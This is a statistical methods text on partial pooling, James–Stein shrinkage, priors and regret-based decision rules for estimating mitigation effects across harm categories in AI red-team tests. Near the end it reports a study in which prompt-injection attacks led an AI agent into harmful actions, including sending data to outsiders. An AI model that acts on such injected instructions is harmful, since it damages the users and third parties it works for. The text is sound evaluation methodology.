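A team can combine the average with the ten separate estimates by partial pooling, which moves each category's estimate part of the way towards the average. An estimate moves further when it is noisier or when the true effects differ less between categories. A hierarchical model pools the estimates by treating the category effects as draws from a common distribution and using all the data to estimate that distribution's mean and spread.

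### How far to move each estimate

If ȳ is the average over all the data and yᵢ is a category's own estimate, the partially pooled estimate is

ȳ + w(yᵢ − ȳ)

A weight w of 0 gives the average and a weight of 1 gives the separate estimate. In between, the estimate misses a fraction 1 − w of the category's true deviation from the average, and keeps a fraction w of the noise. Averaged over the categories, these two errors add

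(1 − w)²T² + w²N

to the mean squared error, where N is the noise variance of yᵢ − ȳ. The sum is smallest at

w = T²/(T² + N)

which is the signal variance divided by the signal variance plus the noise variance.

In the test of 400 responses across ten categories, a category's own estimate has a variance of 0.0169. N is nine-tenths of that, or 0.0152, because each category also makes up a tenth of the average. If T is 8 percentage points, T² is 0.0064 and the weight on the category's own estimate is about 0.30. With an average effect of 15 points, a category measured at −5 points would get a partially pooled estimate of 9 points. Over the ten categories, the typical error is 7.9 points with partial pooling, 9.0 with the average alone and 13.0 with separate estimates.

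At the break-even spread of 12.3 points, partial pooling gives the category estimate and the average equal weight. Its typical error is 9.6 points, compared with 13.0 for either estimate alone. Partial pooling therefore helps most when it is hardest to choose between the two.

### James and Stein's result

The idea goes back to a theorem about measuring several unrelated quantities. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its own measurement. For one or two quantities, no other method has a smaller expected total squared error for every possible set of true values. For three or more, James and Stein gave a formula that does, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961). It pulls every measurement towards a point chosen in advance. With ten measurements, each with a standard error of 1, the obvious estimates have an expected total squared error of 10. The formula's expected error is 2 if all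 the true values equal the chosen point, and rises towards 10 as they move away from it.

The formula multiplies each measurement's distance from the chosen point by

1 − (p − 2)/S

where p is the number of measurements and S is the sum of their squared distances from the point, in squared standard errors. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, show that this is the weight w in another form. If the true values come from a normal distribution, (p − 2)/S estimates the share of the variance that is noise. The formula can also pull towards the average of the measurements, with p − 3 in place of p − 2, so it then needs at least four of them.

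Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict his success rate for the rest of it. The formula gave a weight of 0.21. The total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, in units of the sampling variance. But predicting the group's average for all 18 players would have given about 5.7, so complete pooling would have achieved most of the improvement.

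### Estimating the spread from ten categories

The weight of 0.30 assumes that the team knows T. To estimate T², the team can take the variance of the ten category estimates and subtract the part due to noise. At T = 8, the estimates have an expected variance of about 0.0233, of which 0.0169 is noise and 0.0064 is T². With ten normally distributed estimates, the standard error of their variance is √(2/9) times the true variance, or about 0.011, which is larger than T² itself.

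In about 31% of tests, the estimate of T² would be negative. The team would then set T to zero and use the average for every category. In about 19% of tests, the estimate would exceed 0.0152, and each category's own result would get more than half the weight. Even if all ten true effects were identical, the estimate of T would be 8 points or more in about 19% of tests.

The next table shows how much this uncertainty reduces accuracy. For unknown T, it uses the James–Stein formula, with negative weights set to zero. The last four columns are typical errors in percentage points.

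| Spread, T (points) | Best weight | Partial pooling, T known | Partial pooling, T estimated | Average alone | Separate estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 4.1 | 13.0 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 6.2 | 7.6 | 6.5 | 13.0 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 7.9 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 13.0 |
| 12.3 | 0.50 | 9.6 | 10.5 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 13.0 |

When the team has to estimate T from the same ten results, partial pooling loses its whole advantage over the average at T = 8. It does worse than the average when the spread is smaller and better when it is larger. It beats separate estimates in every row. A team that has no idea how much the effects vary can therefore use partial pooling to guard against a large spread, but it will lose some accuracy if the spread turns out to be small.

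Even with unlimited prompts in each category, the standard error of T² would be about 0.003, nearly half of the true value, because there are only ten category effects to estimate it from. Adding categories helps more than adding prompts. In a study of the infection toxoplasmosis in 36 cities in El Salvador, Efron and Morris estimated the variance between cities at 0.0122, with a standard error of 0.0041, about a third of the estimate.

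In the city data, partial pooling also moved the estimates for smaller groups further towards the average. The highest measured infection rate was 29% above the expected level, with a standard error of 30 points, and partial pooling reduced the excess to 3.5%. The second-highest was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and partial pooling only reduced it to 19%. A red team that has few prompts about hacking and many about fraud should likewise move the hacking estimate further towards the average than the fraud estimate.

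### What a prior on T does

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values of T before the test. It then averages over all values of T, giving more weight to those that fit both the prior and the data. This avoids setting T to exactly zero because of one noisy estimate, but with few categories the choice of prior affects the result.

Suppose the ten estimates average 15 points and have a standard deviation of 15.3, the value expected at T = 8. The table gives the results for three half-normal priors (bell curves cut off at zero) and one flat prior.

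| Prior on T | Average weight on a category's own result | Estimate for a category measured at −5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance that T is below 10 points | 0.11 | 12.7 |
| 95% chance that T is below 20 points | 0.23 | 10.4 |
| 95% chance that T is below 39 points | 0.30 | 9.0 |
| All values equally likely | 0.34 | 8.1 |

The same data therefore support estimates from about 8 to 13 points. The choice would matter to a team that needs an effect of at least 10 points to justify using the mitigation.

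*Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) illustrates the problem using data on the effects of coaching for a college admissions test in eight schools. A flat prior left values of T up to about 20 test points plausible. The inverse-gamma prior, which is common in statistical software and supposedly uninformative, concentrated the result on much smaller values and so pulled the schools' estimates closer together. Gelman notes that data from groups can never rule out a T of zero, so a prior that puts too much probability near zero can dominate the result. With only four or five groups, a flat prior tends to make the estimate of T too large. For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends priors from the half-t family, which are highest at zero and decline gradually, so strong evidence of a large spread can still outweigh them.

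Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, consider meta-analyses of two to five medical studies. They regard overestimating T as often the less harmful mistake, because it moves the analysis towards treating each study separately. In a red-team test, overestimating T would make a real backfire easier to see but would also produce more false signs of backfire. Röver and colleagues also warn that with few studies the conclusion about T may closely resemble the prior, so a red team with few categories should report results under several priors.

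Critics of Bayesian methods object that the choice of prior is subjective. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) reply in *HiBayES* that an explicit prior lets other researchers see and criticize the assumption, and that analysts often know something from earlier tests. This is a fair reply, but when the data are sparse, readers who disagree about the prior will still disagree about the estimate.

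### Uses in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to use hierarchical models for AI tests, mostly to estimate success rates. To estimate a mitigation's effects, a red team would need to add a term for the mitigation and let it vary by category.

HiBayES is a method and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It groups questions into subdomains and domains and partially pools the results at each level. The motive is cost, since solving one agentic task often costs hundreds of dollars, according to the institute's *HiBayES* summary. Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method even for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points.

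In one HiBayES example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated its accuracy at 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, very close to the raw results. But the overall estimate changed more. The raw average over all the answers is about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning, whereas the HiBayES estimate is midway between the two domains. This difference comes from changing the target mix, which a team could do without pooling.

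The example also shows why the prior matters more in small tests. Its prior for the spread between domains has a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, or about 2.5 percentage points near a rate of 50%. The example had thousands of answers, so this prior had little effect. With 20 answers per domain, the same prior would move the two estimates most of the way together, although the true accuracies are far apart.

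I would also avoid the rule in HiBayES, by Luettgau and colleagues, that treats two models as equivalent if one's interval lies wholly inside the other's. In the ten-category test, the interval for a typical category (−10 to 40 points) contains the interval for the average (7 to 23). The category's interval is wide because it has little data, so the rule would count a lack of data as evidence that the effects are the same.

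A strong prior can even determine the conclusion. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) uses a beta-binomial model, which treats a system's success rates on different tasks as draws from one beta distribution (a flexible distribution over rates between 0 and 1). Its example compares two invented systems on three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. System B's true accuracy is 2.5 points higher than System A's on the smallest task and the same on the others. On the smallest task, B got 115 questions right and A got 100. An ordinary bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy included zero, while the Bayesian interval put B ahead by 0.3 to 2.1 points.

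However, the prior carried as much weight as about 4,000 answers per task, and it assumed a success rate of 52.5% for B and 50% for A. The model's estimate of B's lead is about 1.3 points, and that estimate would still have been about 1.2 points if B had also scored 100 out of 200. Longjohn and colleagues used a much weaker prior for their analysis of a real image benchmark.

With many groups, the data can determine the common distribution, and the gains are larger. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, use a mixture of beta distributions to predict success over many attempts from a few. They tested it on 104 combinations of models and benchmarks with 80 recorded attempts per task, using five attempts per task to predict two measures of repeated success over 60 attempts. On sets of 3,600 science questions, the naive method, which treats each task's observed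 rate as its true rate, had an average error of 13.7 percentage points, and the mixture reduced this to 1.4. On sets of 30 competition mathematics problems, the error fell only from 12.9 points to 4.8. This pattern is consistent with a distribution being harder to estimate from few groups, although the benchmarks also differed in difficulty and in the models tested.

This could help a red team estimate how often a persistent attacker would succeed, although the published tests covered only reasoning tasks. Direct estimates were more accurate once there were at least as many recorded attempts as the number for which success was being estimated.

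Some hierarchical models correct for prompts that are too alike. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, group prompts by meaning and assume one success rate for each group. On four sets of attacks against two small open models, with 25 runs for each combination of model and attack set, this reduced prediction errors by 4 to 73%. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. If the ten-category test overstated its number of independent samples by a factor of two, the best weight at T = 8 would be 0.17 instead of 0.30.

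Testers can also use hierarchical models to decide when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software that ends a test when the estimate's 97% interval is narrower than a chosen width, or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine trials of about 200 items with ten runs each, it avoided 57 to 97% of the planned runs and changed the final score by 0.6 percentage points on average. This reduction depends on having many repeated runs, so a team that runs 400 different prompts once each could cut far less. The software samples more cautiously when success rates are below 1%, but none of the trials had a rate that low.

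### Exchangeability and the outlying category

Partial pooling usually assumes that the categories are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the team would make the same predictions if someone shuffled the category names. The effects can still differ between categories, as long as the team had no reason to predict which would be larger. The assumption fails for a filter trained on only some kinds of request, because the team would expect it to work better on those.

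Suppose such a filter has an effect of 23 points in the five categories it was trained on and 7 points in the other five. The average is 15 and T is 8, as before. Partial pooling across all ten categories has a typical error of 7.9 points, even if the team knows T. Using one average for the trained categories and another for the rest reduces the error to 5.8 points. A team that knows something that separates the categories should include it in the model before pooling. Pilditch gives similar advice for stopping rules, warning that coarse groups may hide differences in performance.

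James and Stein's theorem doesn't require exchangeability or any other connection between the quantities, which some critics find absurd. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, discuss a well-known example that adds the share of foreign cars in Chicago to the 18 batting averages. Pulling all 19 numbers towards their average still reduces the expected total error. But if 40% of the cars in a sample are foreign, the method lowers that estimate towards 27%, and if the researcher records the 60% that are domestic instead, the method lowers that estimate towards about the same figure. The two results contradict each other because the foreign and domestic shares then add up to less than 100%.

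Vassend and colleagues accept that the estimates depend on such choices, but reply that pooling reduces the expected total error under either coding. The reduction is small when the true values are far apart, so pooling unrelated quantities brings little benefit. A red team can avoid the contradiction by measuring every category in the same direction. It still has to choose between percentage points and ratios, and pooling moves the estimates for low-baseline categories towards different values on the two scales.

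The theorem also concerns the total error, and partial pooling can make the estimate for one category much worse. Suppose a mitigation has an effect of about 17.7 points in nine categories and −9 in the tenth. The average is again 15 and T is again 8. With a weight of 0.30, the estimate for the tenth category centres on about 8 points, so the team would usually report protection where the mitigation does harm. The typical error there is about 18 points, compared with 13 for the category's own estimate. The category's own estimate would be negative in about 76% of tests, while the partially pooled estimate would be negative in about 8%. In the other nine categories, partial pooling reduces the typical error to about 6 points.

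In the baseball data, the outlier was Roberto Clemente, already known as an exceptional hitter. His early success rate was 40.0%. Partial pooling predicted 29.0% for the rest of the season, and his actual rate was 34.6%. Efron and Morris calculate that pooling could make the expected squared error for one player up to 4.6 times as large as it would be with separate estimates. They suggest limiting how far pooling can move any estimate. A limit of 0.68 standard errors reduces that maximum to 1.5 times and changes the prediction for Clemente to 35.1%. In these data, the limit also raises the total error from 29% to about a third of the total error of separate estimates.

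In the red-team example, the same limit would let an estimate move by about 9 points. A category measured at −9 would end up just below zero instead of at 8, so the team would still see a warning.

Counting negative partially pooled estimates also understates the number of backfires. At T = 8 with normally distributed effects, the mitigation makes about 3% of categories worse, but only about 0.6% would have a negative estimate, because partial pooling shrinks the differences between categories. The team should instead use the model's full probability distribution for each category's effect. If a category's own result is −10 points, its partially pooled estimate is about 8 points, but there is still roughly a 15% chance that the true effect is negative.

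A team interested mainly in the worst case can also leave the estimates unpooled. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, give each prompt an independent prior and calculate, among other things, the lowest refusal rate of any prompt. They ran each of 100 harmful prompts several times. With one run per prompt, an independent prior would leave each prompt's refusal rate almost unknown.

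## Choosing a treatment group by group

Teams often use an estimate, pooled or not, to decide where to switch a mitigation on. For that decision, each category's estimate can be inaccurate as long as it falls on the right side of the threshold. Economists have studied this kind of choice for social programmes and medical treatments, and their results sometimes favour choosing separately for each group even when the average has lower squared error.

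### Regret

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) reviews this work, which measures a decision rule by its regret. Regret is the benefit lost, on average over repeated samples, compared with the best choice under full knowledge. For a single category, regret is the benefit lost by choosing wrongly times the chance of doing so.

In the earlier test of 300 responses, the mitigation was worth having if it lowered attack success by more than 5 points. The true effects were 14 points for fraud, 8 for self-harm and 3 for hacking. Suppose the team makes one choice for all three categories, based on the average. In 84% of tests, it turns the mitigation on everywhere and loses 0.4 points, because hacking is 20% of the mix and the effect there is 2 points below the threshold. In the other 16%, it leaves the mitigation off everywhere and loses 5.4 points. Its average loss, or regret, is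 0.84 × 0.4 + 0.16 × 5.4, or about 1.2 points.

If the team makes a separate choice for each category from that category's own results, it chooses wrongly in 12% of tests for fraud, 35% for self-harm and 43% for hacking. Its average regret, weighted by the category mix, is about 1.0 points. Separate choices are therefore slightly better here, although the separate estimates have a much larger mean squared error (74 against 44).

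A team that ignored the data and always used the mitigation would do better still, with a regret of 0.4. But if the mitigation had no effect, the same policy would lose 5 points every time. A rule's regret depends on the true effects, which the team doesn't know. Under the minimax-regret criterion, the team finds each rule's largest regret over all the effects it considers possible, then chooses the rule whose largest regret is smallest.

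Take a single category whose estimate has a standard error of σ, and suppose the team uses the mitigation whenever the estimate is above the threshold. If the true effect is t points from the threshold, the regret is

t × Φ(−t/σ)

where Φ(−t/σ) is the probability that a normally distributed estimate falls on the wrong side. In the test of 400 responses across ten categories, σ was 13.0 points. The regret is 0.5 points when t is 1, because a mistake costs little, and 0.3 when t is 30, because mistakes are rare. It is largest when t is about 0.75σ, or 9.8 points, where it reaches 0.17σ, or 2.2 points.

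*Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) proposes making a medical trial large enough to keep the largest regret below a set limit, such as the smallest difference that matters to patients. With a limit of 2 points, the red team would need about 25 prompts per version in each category. Detecting a 2-point effect with 80% power would take about 6,600. The significance test needs far more prompts because it has to detect a small effect reliably, even though choosing the wrong version would lose only 2 points.

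### One choice for everyone or one for each group

Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, uses minimax regret to choose between two rules. One assigns each group the treatment that did best within that group, and the other assigns everyone the treatment that did best overall.

A 1999 version of the paper contains a worked example with two equally large groups, A and B. Manski assumes that treatment 1 succeeds for 40% of group A and 60% of group B. Treatment 0's success rates in the two groups vary, but each treatment always succeeds for 50% of people overall. A planner who chooses one treatment for everyone therefore gets a 50% success rate regardless of the data.

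| Success of treatment 0 in A and B | Difference within each group (points) | Success with the best choice in each group | People per cell for guaranteed advantage | People per cell for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 10 | 55% | 70 | 196 |
| 60% and 40% | 20 | 60% | 18 | 48 |
| 70% and 30% | 30 | 65% | 8 | 20 |
| 80% and 20% | 40 | 70% | 5 | 10 |

A cell is one treatment in one group, so the first row needs 280 people in all. The guarantee comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of bounded outcomes strays far from its true value. If the treatments differ by δ within each group, perfect choices gain δ/2 over the single choice, and sampling error costs at most δ × exp(−nδ²) with n people per cell. The gain exceeds the possible loss once n is above 0.69/δ². (The last figure in the table follows from the paper's formula for the t-statistic.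 The paper itself prints 5.)

The guarantee is cautious because it has to hold for every distribution of outcomes. With one person per cell in the first row, separate choices already give an average success rate of 50.5%. The example also suits separate choices unusually well, because the planner can't tell from the average which treatment to use.

Manski uses the last column to criticize researchers who report results for a group only when they are statistically significant. In the first three rows, a planner would have to wait for more than twice as many people as the guarantee requires. Manski would prefer that researchers report group results whenever there is some prior reason to think the best treatment differs between groups.

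The 2004 paper compares the two rules by their largest regret. Manski splits the regret of the single choice into the loss from ignoring real differences between groups, which remains even with unlimited data, and the loss from sampling error. Separate choices have only the loss from sampling error, and with N people per cell their regret is at most 0.30 × √(2/N) when outcomes run from 0 to 1. If the groups can be divided into two equal halves of the population, the single choice can have a regret of 0.5, so one person per cell is enough to guarantee that separate choices have the smaller maximum regret. If one group is 90% of the population and the other is 10%, 19 people per cell would be enough.

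By this standard, a red team with ten equally important categories should choose a version separately for each category, even if it has only one prompt per version in each. But the 0.5 comes from a worst case that few teams would consider possible, in which the mitigation stops every attack in half of the categories and makes every attack succeed in the other half.

When effects are more ordinary, the better rule depends on how close the average is to the threshold. The next table gives the regret for the ten-category test, with an average effect of 15 points and a spread (T) of 8.

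| Threshold (points) | One choice for all | Separate choices | Choices from partially pooled estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 15 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

If any positive effect justifies the mitigation, the team should use it in every category. If the mitigation needs an effect of 15 points to be worth using, the average effect is exactly at the threshold, and making a single choice for all categories is no better than tossing a coin. Choosing separately for each category then halves the regret.

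### If the groups can differ without limit

In *Minimax regret treatment choice with finite samples*, Stoye (2009) calculates exact minimax-regret rules instead of bounds. If the planner places no limit on how much outcomes can differ between groups, the minimax-regret rule chooses each group's treatment using only that group's data, however few there are.

The reason is that total regret is a weighted sum with one term for each group, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each group. If any combination of effects is possible, the worst case for hacking is the same whatever the effects on fraud and self-harm are. A minimax-regret rule is also the best response to some "least favourable" prior, the beliefs under which the planner can expect the greatest regret. Without limits on how much the effects differ between groups, that prior treats the groups as independent, so data on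 fraud give no information about hacking.

Choosing group by group gives an odd result when the groups are very small. If a characteristic such as income varies continuously, no future person will exactly match anyone in the trial, so each one is a new group without data. As Opocher explains, the minimax-regret rule then treats each person with a probability of one half, whatever the trial found. Likewise, if a red team counted every prompt as its own category, the rule would be to toss a coin to decide whether to apply the mitigation to each new prompt, even if the mitigation had stopped every attack in the test.

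Tetenov (2017), in *Treatment choice with many covariate values*, argues that this standard is unreasonable because it compares the planner with someone who could use arbitrarily complicated rules. Real policies have to be simple enough to explain and carry out. If the planner chooses from a limited set of rules, the largest regret falls with the square root of the sample size, without assuming anything about how effects vary between people.

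Such a rule can still be hard to evaluate. Tetenov's example is a job-training programme with 11,204 applicants. Training all of them would raise earnings by an estimated $383 per person after costs. The best linear rule based on education and previous earnings would train 90% of applicants and raise the estimated gain to $712, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of $107 to a gain of $1,532.

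A more general objection is that a planner who commits to a minimax-regret rule may want to abandon it after seeing the data. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, suggest checking whether the least favourable prior, updated with the results, still describes a reasonable person's beliefs. The coin toss clearly fails this check, but the check also matters in less extreme cases, such as the ten-category test. There, the case for separate choices depends on the possibility that the average effect is close to the threshold. If the threshold is zero and the team has measured an average of 15 points with a standard error of 4.1, it has good reason to dismiss that possibility.

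### A limit on the differences

Pooling becomes useful again once the planner assumes a limit on how much the groups can differ. Stoye (2012), in *Minimax regret treatment choice with covariates or with limited validity of experiments*, finds that making one choice for everyone minimizes maximum regret if the limit is low enough, while choosing separately for each group does so if it is high enough.

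Suppose the team assumes that no category's effect is more than κ points from the average. Unless κ is very small, the single choice has its largest regret when the average is at the threshold, with half of the categories κ points above it and half κ points below. Either decision is then wrong by κ points for half of the categories, so the regret is κ/2. The largest regret of separate choices is 0.17σ for any κ. The two are equal when κ is 0.34σ, which is 4.4 points in the ten-category test.

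Ishihara and Kurisu (2022; published 2025) develop a rule between these two in *Shrinkage Methods for Treatment Choice*. Like James and Stein, they move each group's estimate partway towards the average, but choose the distance to limit regret instead of squared error. The planner treats a group if its adjusted estimate is positive. Finding the exact minimax-regret rule is difficult with many groups, so they minimize an upper bound on the regret, which requires finding only one number for each group.

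When all the estimates have the same standard error, this rule's largest regret is never higher than that of separate choices. With very many groups, the rule is strictly better than both alternatives if κ is between 0.34σ and 0.75σ. The general bounds for a limited number of groups are less favourable, and with ten groups they narrowly fail to give any such range. But using κ/2 for the single choice gives a range of about 4.4 to 8.8 points in the ten-category test.

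The shrinkage rule reduces the largest regret modestly. When κ is 4.4 points, the largest regret is 2.2 points for both the single choice and separate choices, and at most 1.8 for the shrinkage rule, which gives each category's own estimate a weight of about 0.4. When κ is 6 points, the largest regret is 3.0 for the single choice, 2.2 for separate choices and at most 2.1 for shrinkage. When κ is above 8.8 points, the shrinkage rule is the same as choosing separately.

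The limit has to come from outside the test, and it is safer to set it too high than too low. If the assumed limit κ is at or above the true limit, Ishihara and Kurisu prove that their rule still does no worse than separate choices when the standard errors are equal. If the true limit is twice κ, they guarantee only that the rule's largest regret is at most three times as large.

### Choosing a few groups from many

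Sometimes the planner can treat only a fixed number of groups. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, study how to choose K of M groups when every group costs the same to treat. They measure success by the chosen groups' total benefit as a share of the total from the best possible choice.

The usual approach is to estimate each group's effect accurately and choose the K groups with the highest estimates. If effects range from 0 to 1, estimating one group's effect to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² samples, so estimating all M takes on the order of M/ε². Casacuberta and Hardt show that a planner can typically get a fraction 1 − ε of the best total benefit with only about M/ε samples, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor.

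The method is the usual one with rougher estimates. Suppose the planner estimates every effect to within ρ. Any group more than 2ρ above the true cut-off will then be among the K highest estimates, and any group more than 2ρ below it will not. Mistakes can therefore only involve groups within 2ρ of the cut-off, and swapping two of those loses at most 4ρ. If the effects are spread out fairly evenly, the share of groups that close to the cut-off is also proportional to ρ, so the total loss is proportional to ρ². To keep the loss near ε, the planner needs an accuracy of about √ε, which takes 1/ε samples per group. Ignoring constants, a loss of 4% requires an accuracy of roughly 0.2 instead of 0.04, and 25 samples per group instead of 625.

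The constants are large, however. Suppose there are ten groups, the planner can treat five, and the effects follow a symmetric, hump-shaped distribution. To guarantee 95% of the best benefit with 95% confidence, the planner would need about 21,000 samples with rough estimates and 190,000 with accurate ones, according to the paper's formulas. Casacuberta and Hardt recommend M/ε as a rule of thumb, which gives only 200. They base this rule on their experiments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

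The result also requires smoothness, meaning that no narrow range of effects contains far more than its share of the groups. This condition fails if half of the groups have an effect of 0.5 − 2ε and the other half 0.5 + 2ε. The planner then needs estimates accurate to about ε to tell the two halves apart, which again takes M/ε² samples. But with such similar effects, even choosing groups at random does fairly well. If ε is 5%, the effects are 0.4 and 0.6, and a random choice gets 83% of the best benefit on average. Treating 15% more groups at random would raise the total benefit to 95% of the original target.

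The planner can use the rough estimates to count how many groups lie near the cut-off. If too many do, Casacuberta and Hardt suggest collecting more data or changing K slightly to move the cut-off to where there are fewer groups.

### Five field trials

Casacuberta and Hardt tested the method with data from five randomized trials:

| Treatment | Outcome | People after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Small school classes in Tennessee | Test scores | 3,712 |
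| One-time grants to very poor households in India | Household spending | 864 |
| Job training in the United States | Annual earnings | 722 |
| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | Headache severity | 301 |
| Liquorice gargle before surgery | Throat pain | 233 |

They divided the people in each trial into groups in several ways, for example by school, age or previous earnings. They treated the measured effect in each group as its true effect and rescaled the effects to run from 0 to 1. They then simulated samples, chose the K groups with the highest estimates, and repeated the process 50 times for each setting.

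The choices were close to the best possible even with fewer samples than the M/ε formula predicts. With the number of samples set by the formula, on average fewer than 5% of the possible values of K missed the target. In those cases, treating one extra group was always enough to reach it.

These tests support the argument about the cut-off, but they are a poor guide to how many samples a real trial needs. Each simulated sample was a yes-or-no draw, with the group's rescaled effect as the probability of "yes", rather than a person from the trials. Such a draw is far less noisy than a comparison of treated and untreated people. If category effects in a red-team test range from 0 to 30 points, and the variance is the same as in the ten-category example, it would take at least 15 prompts per version to get as much information as one draw provides. For 30 groups and a target of 95%, the formula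 gives about 4,250 draws, which is more than the number of people in any of the five filtered datasets.

The "true" effects were also uncertain, because a group could have as few as three treated and three untreated people. Noise in such small groups can make their effects look more different than they are, which can change how hard it is to choose among them.

### Allocating human review

The closest equivalent for an AI developer is a mitigation with limited capacity. Suppose human reviewers can check flagged conversations in only three of ten harm categories, and the effects of review have the same average (15 points) and spread (8 points) as in the ten-category test. The three categories where review helps most would have an average effect of about 23.5 points.

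With 400 responses, the estimates are noisy, but the three categories with the highest estimates would still have an average true effect of about 19.5 points, or 83% of the best possible. Only part of that 83% is due to the estimates. The mitigation works in nearly every category, so three chosen at random would already reach 64%.

To reach 95%, the team would need about 3,000 responses. Estimating every category's effect with a standard error of 5% of the best average, or 1.2 points, would take about 49,000. The saving has the same cause as in the theorem. The chosen categories' advantage over the average is r times the largest possible advantage, where

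r = T/√(T² + σ²)

is the correlation between the estimates and the true effects. When σ is small, the shortfall is roughly proportional to σ², so halving it takes about twice the data. Halving a standard error takes four times the data.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to an input filter that the team can switch on in every category at little extra cost, because there is no fixed number of places to fill. The team should instead compare each category with its threshold. Mistakes near the threshold still do little harm. Tetenov shows that regret falls faster as the sample grows if few cases lie near the point of indifference.

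Casacuberta and Hardt also assume that treatment never does harm. If a mitigation backfires in most categories, a team that always picks three may use it where it increases harm. The assumption that every category takes equal work may not hold either, because reviewing 50,000 flagged conversations takes far more work than reviewing 500. The team should then compare the expected reduction in harm per hour of review, which also lets it give more weight to more serious harms. Finally, attackers may move to the categories that nobody reviews, and a test run before the allocation can't measure that.

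A team that has to publish the effect in each category still needs accurate estimates. The 400 responses may be enough to choose three categories fairly well, but the estimates for those three will be too high on average because of the optimizer's curse.

### The loss and the assumed differences

The recommendations conflict partly because they minimize different losses. Suppose half of the ten categories have effects 8 points above the average and the other half 8 points below. The average is the better predictor by squared error, because separate estimates are more accurate only when the spread is above 12.3 points. But if effects can differ from the average by up to 8 points, the maximum regret is 4.0 points for a single choice and 2.2 for separate choices. Squared error counts the noise in an estimate even when the estimate leads to the right decision, while maximum regret allows for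 the possibility that the average is at the threshold, where it is least useful.

Both measures give errors in either direction the same weight, which a safety team may not want. Opocher describes a version of minimax regret, developed by Tetenov in 2012, that weights the two kinds of mistake differently. If wrongly leaving a mitigation off counts ten times as much as wrongly switching it on, a team choosing separately for each category should use the mitigation unless the category's estimate is more than 0.85 standard errors below the threshold, which is 11 points in the ten-category test.

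The other source of disagreement is what each method assumes about the differences between groups. Stoye's 2009 result allows differences of any size, so it rules out pooling. In the ten-category test, a single choice for all categories has a lower maximum regret than separate choices if the differences are limited to 4 points, but a higher one if the limit is 5 points. The separate estimates have standard errors of 13 points, so the test can't show which limit is right. The team has to justify the limit with evidence from earlier tests or knowledge of how the mitigation works.

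## Rare and catastrophic harms

A mitigation can stop many minor harms and still fail to stop a rare, severe one. This is the most serious objection to reporting only an average effect, because the average gives every harmful response the same weight, however much damage it could do.

### When the average improves and the expected harm grows

Suppose 99% of the attacks on a system ask for spam and 1% ask for help with biological weapons. A mitigation cuts the success rate for spam from 40% to 20%, but raises the rate for biological weapons from 1% to 3%. The team considers one harmful response about biological weapons as bad as 10,000 about spam. For every 10,000 attacks, the results are:

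| | Without mitigation | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Successful spam attacks | 3,960 | 1,980 |
| Successful biological weapons attacks | 1 | 3 |
| Overall attack success rate | 39.6% | 19.8% |
| Severity-weighted harm | 13,960 | 31,980 |

The average effect is a fall of 19.8 percentage points, but the weighted harm more than doubles. The mitigation does more harm than good at any weight above 990.

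Squared error can be small even when the estimate for a rare, catastrophic harm is far off. If the team uses the average to predict both category effects and weights the errors by the target mix, the root-mean-square error is only 2.2 points. The prediction is almost exactly right for spam but about 22 points too high for biological weapons, which make up 1% of the mix. Weighting the categories equally would raise the error to 15 points, but it would still count an error on spam as heavily as an equally large error on biological weapons.

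*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes a possible real case of a defence that made attacks succeed less often but made the worst outcomes more common. The paper grades the worst action an AI agent takes under attack from 0 (no harm) to 6 (a chain of escalating harmful actions). The grade depends on whether the action can be undone, whether it affects other people and whether it gives someone new access. In 50 episodes with GPT-4o mini, a defence called spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of outcomes graded 5 or 6 rose from one to three. Outcomes graded 4, such as sending data to an outsider, fell from 30 to 24. In this sample, the defence therefore did more harm than good if an outcome graded 5 or 6 is more than three times as bad as one graded 4.

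Four grave outcomes are too few to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the attacks which got through became more dangerous. Even if the defence made no difference, at least three of the four would occur in the defended episodes about 31% of the time. The evidence that the defence helped is just as weak, since the 8-point fall has a standard error of about 10 points.

Medical trials have the same difficulty when they combine several outcomes into one. *Sample size requirement in trials that use the composite endpoint* reviews 63 heart trials, many of which combined death, heart attack and revascularization (a procedure to restore blood flow). Revascularization was the least important of these outcomes, but it was the most common and showed the largest treatment effect. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* warns that a combined outcome is misleading when its more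 important components are rarer.

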